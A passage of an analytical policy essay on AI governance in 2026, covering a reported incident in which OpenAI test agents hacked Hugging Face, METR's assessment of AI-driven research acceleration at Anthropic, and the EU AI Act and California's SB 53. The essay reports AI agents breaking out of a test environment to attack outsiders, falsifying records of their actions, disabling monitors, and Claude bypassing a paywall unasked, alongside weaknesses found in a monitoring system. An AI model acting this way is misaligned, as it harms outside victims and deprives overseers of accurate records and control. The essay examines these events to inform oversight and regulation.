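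The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Most methods of control rely on accurate records. If more capable models learn to conceal their reasoning as well, stronger barriers may only postpone a worse incident. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project had already rejected the idea that control is sufficient without alignment. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended AI behaviour, according to Defense One (2026).

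*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, which Archer (2026) wrote with Nobel Suhendra, explains the same behaviour differently. It argues that a truly general intelligence would notice and question a task that had stopped making sense, whereas these models carried on with the plot they had been given. This fits the agents that spent days on impossible tasks, but it fits less well with those that called the attack unethical and refused to join. A victim's servers need the same repairs whether the intruder rebelled or merely failed to question its task.

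Security practitioners have mostly seen the incident as negligence. In their view, a company ran software it knew to be dangerous, connected it to systems that could reach the internet, and ignored several alarms. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". They object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" because they think these words help a company present a foreseeable failure as a scientific mystery. They also consider it significant that OpenAI has fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes, but they do not show that it fired them for this reason.

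The dates in the table support the security practitioners' reading, at least for July 2026. Better-behaved models would have helped, but so would someone with the authority and willingness to stop the run on 27 June. The practitioners' reading is weaker as a forecast, because OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and the agents still got out. A company that follows ordinary good practice could therefore still be surprised by the next model.

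OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, if applied to the 700 attackers, would leave about seven. Because the agents depended on one another's discoveries, seven might have failed. But in a test with more agents, or with agents that need less help, even a small remaining tendency to attack could be enough for an attack to succeed. Control of this kind provides a large margin of safety, but that margin shrinks as the models improve unless the controls improve too.

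### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

In a September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They also agree with safety researchers that the problem is urgent and that controlling more capable agents will take new research. Unlike the safety researchers, however, they think companies will do more good by spending an additional dollar on control than on alignment.

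They conceded that they had neglected the risks of development and testing and had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underrated how uneven AI progress can be, so they had underestimated how fast models might improve in a single field such as hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about precautions damages their case for markets. In 2025 they expected firms to control their AI systems because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. The Hugging Face attack was bad for business, but OpenAI had still left its monitors off. Their concession about hacking weakens their case for resilience, which depends on defenders usually gaining more from new AI than attackers do. They now think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage, and they call for urgent work to return it to defenders.

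They maintain that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the harm is still small. In this incident, the agents were indeed bad at hiding their tracks, did limited damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to notice what its agents were doing, and Hugging Face, which noticed sooner, is a technology company with unusual expertise in AI. Anthropic didn't discover its three intrusions until it looked for them. Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from the evidence, so the known cases will always make early detection look more reliable than it is.

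Noticing a problem also helps little unless someone acts on it. An OpenAI team saw the unauthorised behaviour in May, when it had caused almost no harm, but the tests continued for weeks.

### Their remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear in law that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill in October that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Lopez worries about agents that copy themselves to rented servers and end up with no identifiable owner, but says nobody has yet documented one. For now, a clear liability rule would cover the known cases.

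Liability might not have changed OpenAI's decisions in May. The damage to Hugging Face was limited, and compensation for limited damage costs less than a long delay to frontier research. For liability to cost more than the delay, courts would have to make the company pay for the larger disaster it risked, as Weil proposes, or impose penalties that do not depend on the damage. Slabe would go further and create a criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm.

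Investment in control includes research into better methods and work to turn existing methods into tools that engineers can easily use. The incident supports investing in tools more than in research, because OpenAI's existing monitor was good enough to catch these agents. Research becomes more important if future agents learn to disable monitors, as some agents inside OpenAI already have.

Kapoor and Narayanan place most hope in standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They see these as a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such standards could specify who receives an alert, who must act on it and who may restart a test. They address the failure in June and July more directly than liability does, because the alarms worked but the organisation did not respond to them.

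### Whether the deployment claim survives

The incident contradicts the claim that AI's risks arise from deploying it, not from developing it. A test harmed a company that had never adopted the model. Someone could defend the claim by calling the test a deployment, because the agents were running on real computers with a path to the internet. But deployment would then include much of what happens inside a laboratory, and regulators could no longer use the claim as a reason to wait until a product reaches customers.

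A narrower version of the claim still holds. An AI cannot misdiagnose a patient or refuse someone a loan until an organisation gives it that job, and most of the harms and benefits in workplaces still depend on such decisions. But the claim fails for abilities that a model can use against outsiders without anyone's permission, and hacking is the clearest example so far. The distinction between capability and power also fails for these abilities, because the agents used the skill that OpenAI was measuring to gain power over Hugging Face's servers.

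Rules that take effect only when a model is released come too late for these abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan's governance standards would apply earlier, while a company is still training and testing, so their remedies go further than their original theory did. OpenAI has already adopted one such rule. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI wrote that rule and can relax it without anyone else's approval.

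## Powerful models kept inside AI companies

The models that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. AI companies also use unreleased models deliberately, to write code, run experiments and look for flaws in widely used systems. By the time customers can choose whether to adopt a model, its maker may already have used it to build a stronger one or to learn something no outsider knows. If so, the company's internal use determines some of AI's effects before the model is released.

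### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

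METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The result depends on which models and methods are used in the calculation.

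| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well the results predict performance on messier work.

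METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably have automated researchers good enough to replace its whole human research staff. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

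People who saw only released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit Anthropic making one sudden jump and then continuing at its usual pace. That explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are on the graph.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

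AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute 50 points of progress a year. If the total doubles from 100 points to 200 and compute still contributes 50, methods must contribute 150, three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the total, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before for the total to double.

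Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*E*). Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *E*). If *E* stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

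This estimate is sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments have equal weight. If labour counted for 70 per cent and experiments for 30 per cent, tripling the rate would take about 4.8 times as much labour. If labour counted for one-third, it would take 27 times as much.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's day and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Even if coding then took no time at all, the researcher could at most double the other work, and therefore the amount of useful code. The reported eightfold rise exceeds that limit. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, though others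 at METR disagree. Some of the extra code may be less useful.

### A threshold that Anthropic judges for itself

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk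 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amendment to the company's S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said the decision reflected its general pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not what it had seen its current ones do. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction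 of the company's research. A customer who read only the statement about the released model would have missed the more important statement about the company's research.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it was met, and controlled most of the evidence. It redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, a weakness that also affected its work at OpenAI.

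The conclusion may still be right. Anthropic let METR publish a finding that makes the company look more dangerous, and it gave the evaluators far more information than any law required. But the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Unreleased models have also produced knowledge that affects everyone who uses the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online data. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods instead of repairing the software that uses them.

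The companies told the United States government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), told the public that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

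Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They say they test for such abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing the methods now would give attackers the same head start. The companies have no interest in delaying the repair, since both have moved up their own switch to safer cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

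Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing harmless results and holding back dangerous ones is close to normal practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells whoever can fix it before making it public.

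Here, though, the first to know included the NSA, which both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. These jobs conflict because a weakness that foreigners have not yet heard about is useful for spying. There is no evidence that the NSA has exploited these discoveries. Still, a bank in Brazil that relies on the same cryptography had no say in when it would learn of the danger. The Rupture Brief describes the knowledge as "the private holding of two AI labs and the government officials they consult". By December, the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

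Part of this episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A defence was available before the attack, because governments had already approved post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. However, how much time defenders gained depended on which companies happened to find the weaknesses first and what they chose to do next. Slow adoption of the standards also leaves defenders exposed for longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded a hospital's traffic before it switched to safer methods may still be able to read that traffic later.

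### One model for two groups of users

A company can take a middle course between secrecy and general release by choosing who may use its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement for its Astra model in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

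There is a good case for such a policy. A security team searching its own network for flaws needs the same skills as an intruder, so a company that blocked those skills for everyone would also hinder defenders. Giving defenders early access also helps offset the slower adoption of new models by hospitals and banks than by attackers.

Anthropic sets the conditions for access to Mythos and decides who meets them. By contrast, American laboratories that want to work with the most dangerous germs must register with federal agencies under published regulations, and they can appeal if refused. Anthropic has a market incentive to choose users carefully, because a serious crime committed with Mythos would damage its reputation. It has less incentive to be fair to the applicants it rejects. A small security firm without Mythos may lose business to a larger one that has it, and few people would hear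 of the refusal.

The companies have the same discretion over research. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the same statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Academics who look for weaknesses to warn people about them are also developing attacks. Unless the companies make exceptions for these researchers, their own staff will be able to use the strongest models for this work, while independent cryptographers will not.

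### Why outsiders see little of internal use

Customers can't penalize an AI company for practices they don't know about. Someone who pays for Claude can compare its answers with ChatGPT's, but can't judge how carefully Anthropic supervises models that it hasn't released. Competition may even reward a company for relying more heavily on such models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

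Courts usually need an injured person to bring a case. Successful research injures nobody, even if it gives one company a large and lasting advantage, and someone harmed by a secret discovery may never learn the cause. Safety regulators mostly deal with products on sale. They learn about internal use when the law requires the company to report it or when something goes wrong in public. The S-1 is a partial exception because securities law requires a prospectus to warn investors about serious risks, but it protects people who buy the shares. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR could not publish.

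Among outsiders, inspectors invited by the companies see the most of these models. Earlier in 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR and Redwood Research later found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

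A company's internal use of its models can also harm outsiders, even without a dramatic attack. Bot Mutiny describes an internal statistics project at Anthropic in which Claude, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia. The harm was small. Anthropic confirmed the incident and said that Claude had not touched individual voters' records.

### The reply that power still requires use

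Defenders of the deployment view can reply that a better training method brings a company no money or power until the company uses the resulting model, usually by selling a product that customers, courts and regulators can judge. METR's findings give this reply some support. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

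Research may also run into physical limits. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop by which AI could improve itself into three steps: more capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce more capable AI. METR's results considerably strengthened Davidson's belief in the first step, because about two years of progress on the index had produced an unexpectedly large amount of extra labour.

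The second step remains the main uncertainty, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson thinks the results count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The results do not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so a company that could not expand its data centres might find fewer of them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

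Rivals may also catch up. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which is good evidence that neither had a monopoly on the ability, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But a six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If every company's pace doubles, a six-month gap represents as much progress as a one-year gap did before. And if the lead passes between two or three companies, power remains with those few companies.

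The reply is weaker for abilities that a company can use by itself than for products that need a buyer. Anthropic doesn't need customers to speed up its own research. A company or government with a secret way to break encryption could use it immediately, and anyone who tried to seize power with AI would need obedient systems more than paying users. Using these abilities is still a separate step from inventing them, but the same people take both steps.

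### What measurements would decide

The most useful measurement would be how quickly a company's methods improve when its compute is held constant. Every few months, an evaluator could record how much compute the company needs to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount kept falling faster and faster, the feedback loop would be strong. If it fell faster for a year and then returned to its old trend, limits on experiments would have ended the acceleration.

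Testing researchers directly has become harder. In trials of AI's effect on programmers, METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore miss many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably underestimate its effect. This is one reason to measure the company's results instead of comparing people with and without AI. Surveys are also a poor substitute. A May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample.

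If companies reported important internal results to an independent body on the day they obtained them, that body could later measure how many months each secret advantage lasted before a rival or an open-weight model matched it. Short gaps, with many companies catching up, would support the reply. Long or widening gaps would suggest that a few companies were getting far ahead before customers could respond. The cryptographic discoveries would have been a useful first entry, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact dates, among other facts.

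It would also help to know how much of each company's compute goes to its own research and how much to serving customers. A company that devoted most of its chips to customers would depend on pleasing them. If the share for internal research kept growing and investors paid for it, customers would lose leverage. The check Anthropic dropped on the split between capabilities and safety would have covered part of this question.

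Companies already hold most of the data for these measurements, and outsiders cannot collect it without their help. Proposed speed limits on AI self-improvement would need the same data, since a regulator could not enforce a limit if only the company could measure the pace.

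## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Two laws already require AI companies to give officials some of the information that outsiders lack. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers nearly every kind of AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and covers only frontier models. Both place duties on the company that builds a model, and those duties could in principle apply before any customer adopts it.

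### What the two laws require

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every company that offers one in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for the makers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

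SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections.

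| | EU AI Act (most advanced models) | SB 53 (large frontier developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must meet the state of the art | The company sets its own framework and must follow it |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office | To California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Internal use | Disputed | The company must assess catastrophic risk |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | California's attorney general |
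| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework contains fewer commitments that they can be penalized for breaking. The penalty clause, Business and Professions Code § 22757.15, also covers large developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident or make certain false statements. The EU lets companies rely on a code of practice, which most of the relevant ones have signed, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

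### Rules for models and rules for uses

The AI Act also regulates high-risk uses, such as recruitment, policing and border control, whatever kind of AI is involved. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the firm must meet the high-risk duties and OpenAI the model duties.

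The high-risk rules fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory best because they apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. But the EU has postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). Data Protection Report (2026) lists the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
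| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards companies can use to comply. It also means more than three years will pass between the Act's entry into force in August 2024 and its first duties on high-risk uses. Generative AI took about as long to reach 45 per cent of American workers. SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

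### What the fines are worth

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a model provider with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3 per cent of that turnover, or €600 million, which is about 11 days' revenue. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year.

A company also has to consider how likely it is to be caught. If *d* is the chance that officials discover a breach, prove it and impose the full fine, *F*, the expected fine is *d* × *F*. Suppose the rules require the precaution from the earlier example, which costs 50 million in either currency, and the company cares only about money.

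| Chance of the full fine | Expected EU fine | Expected SB 53 penalty (one violation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €600 million | $1 million |
| 25% | €150 million | $250,000 |
| 5% | €30 million | $50,000 |
| 1% | €6 million | $10,000 |

Under the EU rules, the fine alone makes the precaution worth paying for if the company's chance of being caught is above about 8.3 per cent. The SB 53 penalty for a single violation is less than the precaution would cost, even if the company were certain to be caught. California would have to prove 50 separate violations in that case for the penalties to match the cost, and 500 if the chance of being caught were 10 per cent.

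Officials therefore need to find breaches before an accident exposes them. In the earlier example, the accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening without the precaution. If the Commission would learn of the breach only from the accident, the expected fine is €6 million and the company skips the precaution.

The Commission has some ways to find out earlier. It can demand documents and test models itself, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information is "finable on its own". Before the Commission had these powers, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed only in June 2026. But officials can't demand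 an existing report on an incident the company hasn't noticed, and Anthropic did not notice its own three intrusions until it reviewed its records.

The fine may also be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. If the company expects to pay only half the maximum, the break-even chance doubles to about 17 per cent. Political pressure may also make a fine less likely. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

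Losing access to the European market would cost a company far more than 11 days' revenue. The European Commission says it can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces another fine, so this power is less direct than the California DMV's power over robotaxis. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the market, which the Commission's account contradicts. He argued more convincingly that a restriction might achieve little if people could still reach the model online.

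### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Act's first serious test is the series of attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. MLex also reported that OpenAI's models had been involved in another hacking incident, against a German website.

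Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, so it sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

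On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

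The Commission would open an investigation about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit was faster, at four months, but the Commission did not have to wait for a court before demanding evidence.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(8) still excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI was testing a prototype that it did not intend to release, which seems to fit this exclusion exactly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

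The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it, so the phrase does not seem to cover this incident.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had set out the legal argument for this before the attacks, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025):

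1. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system for its own use in the EU.
2. Companies rarely use a bare model for their own work. They connect it to software, tools and permissions, and the result is an AI system.
3. When a company puts its model into such a system and the system into service, the Act's introductory text treats the model as being on the market.
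4. The duties on the model therefore begin at that point, even if no customer ever uses it.

The EU AI Act's introductory text exempts some models used only for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, a frontier model that writes code for its maker's European staff would fall under the Act. The Act could therefore apply to a model months before its release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

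Pistillo's argument is stronger for a coding assistant than for a hacking test, because a company still testing a prototype has not obviously put it into service. Pistillo also accepts that research, testing and development before any use, internal or external, arguably fall outside the Act. A test that an American company runs on American computers also may not count as use in the EU.

The Commission could instead rely on Article 55, which requires companies to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be easier to argue for a model that later went on sale than for a prototype that never did.

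The exemption writes the deployment claim into law. Its drafters assumed, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, that a model can do little harm to the public before someone puts it to use. If courts read the exemption broadly, Europe's main AI law will not cover the most serious known loss of control. If they accept the Commission's reading, "the market" will include some activity inside laboratories, and companies will no longer be able to assume that their duties begin at release.

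Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks a case-by-case approach leaves too much uncertainty. He told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability" rather than with a public release. If the exemption covers such tests, he wants the EU to change the law.

### Why SB 53 missed the attack

SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would have made those assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. The summaries still give public authorities more information than they would otherwise receive about models like those METR studied at Anthropic.

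Even so, the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. By contrast, the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways after a near miss.

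California therefore had to sue OpenAI under its general laws on public nuisance and deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. A budget bill included a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down.

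Despite the threat, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on frontier models by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still advising California on how to put SB 53 into practice.

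Federal legislation on frontier AI could still replace these laws. A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, and a strong one could close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But if Congress pre-empted the states without imposing equivalent duties, companies would no longer have to tell any American authority about the catastrophic risks of their internal models. SB 53 itself pre-empts city and county rules on frontier models in California.

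### Whether the rules protect large companies

Regulation can also concentrate power. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies promote standards that match their own practices because they know rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. It says AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do.

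The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose that documentation, testing and legal advice cost €10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €20 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that earns €100 million. The EU's maximum fine is also proportionally heavier for the smaller company, at €15 million, or 15 per cent of its revenue, compared with 3 per cent for the larger one.

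Defenders of the laws can reply that the expensive duties don't apply to most small companies. A company below the EU's systemic-risk threshold mainly has to produce documents. In California, a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million publishes a less demanding transparency report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and the penalty clause does not apply to it. A developer that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can probably also afford legal advice.

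This is a good answer for now, but thresholds have problems. As chips improve, more companies will cross a fixed computing threshold, although the Commission can change the EU's. A revenue threshold can miss a dangerous company. An investor-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research could fall into SB 53's lighter category, even though it would have no customers to influence it.

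SB 53's history offers some direct evidence on regulatory capture. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Wiener. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the reportable incidents. Legislators may have had good reasons for some of these changes, but all of them reduced what a developer stood to lose.

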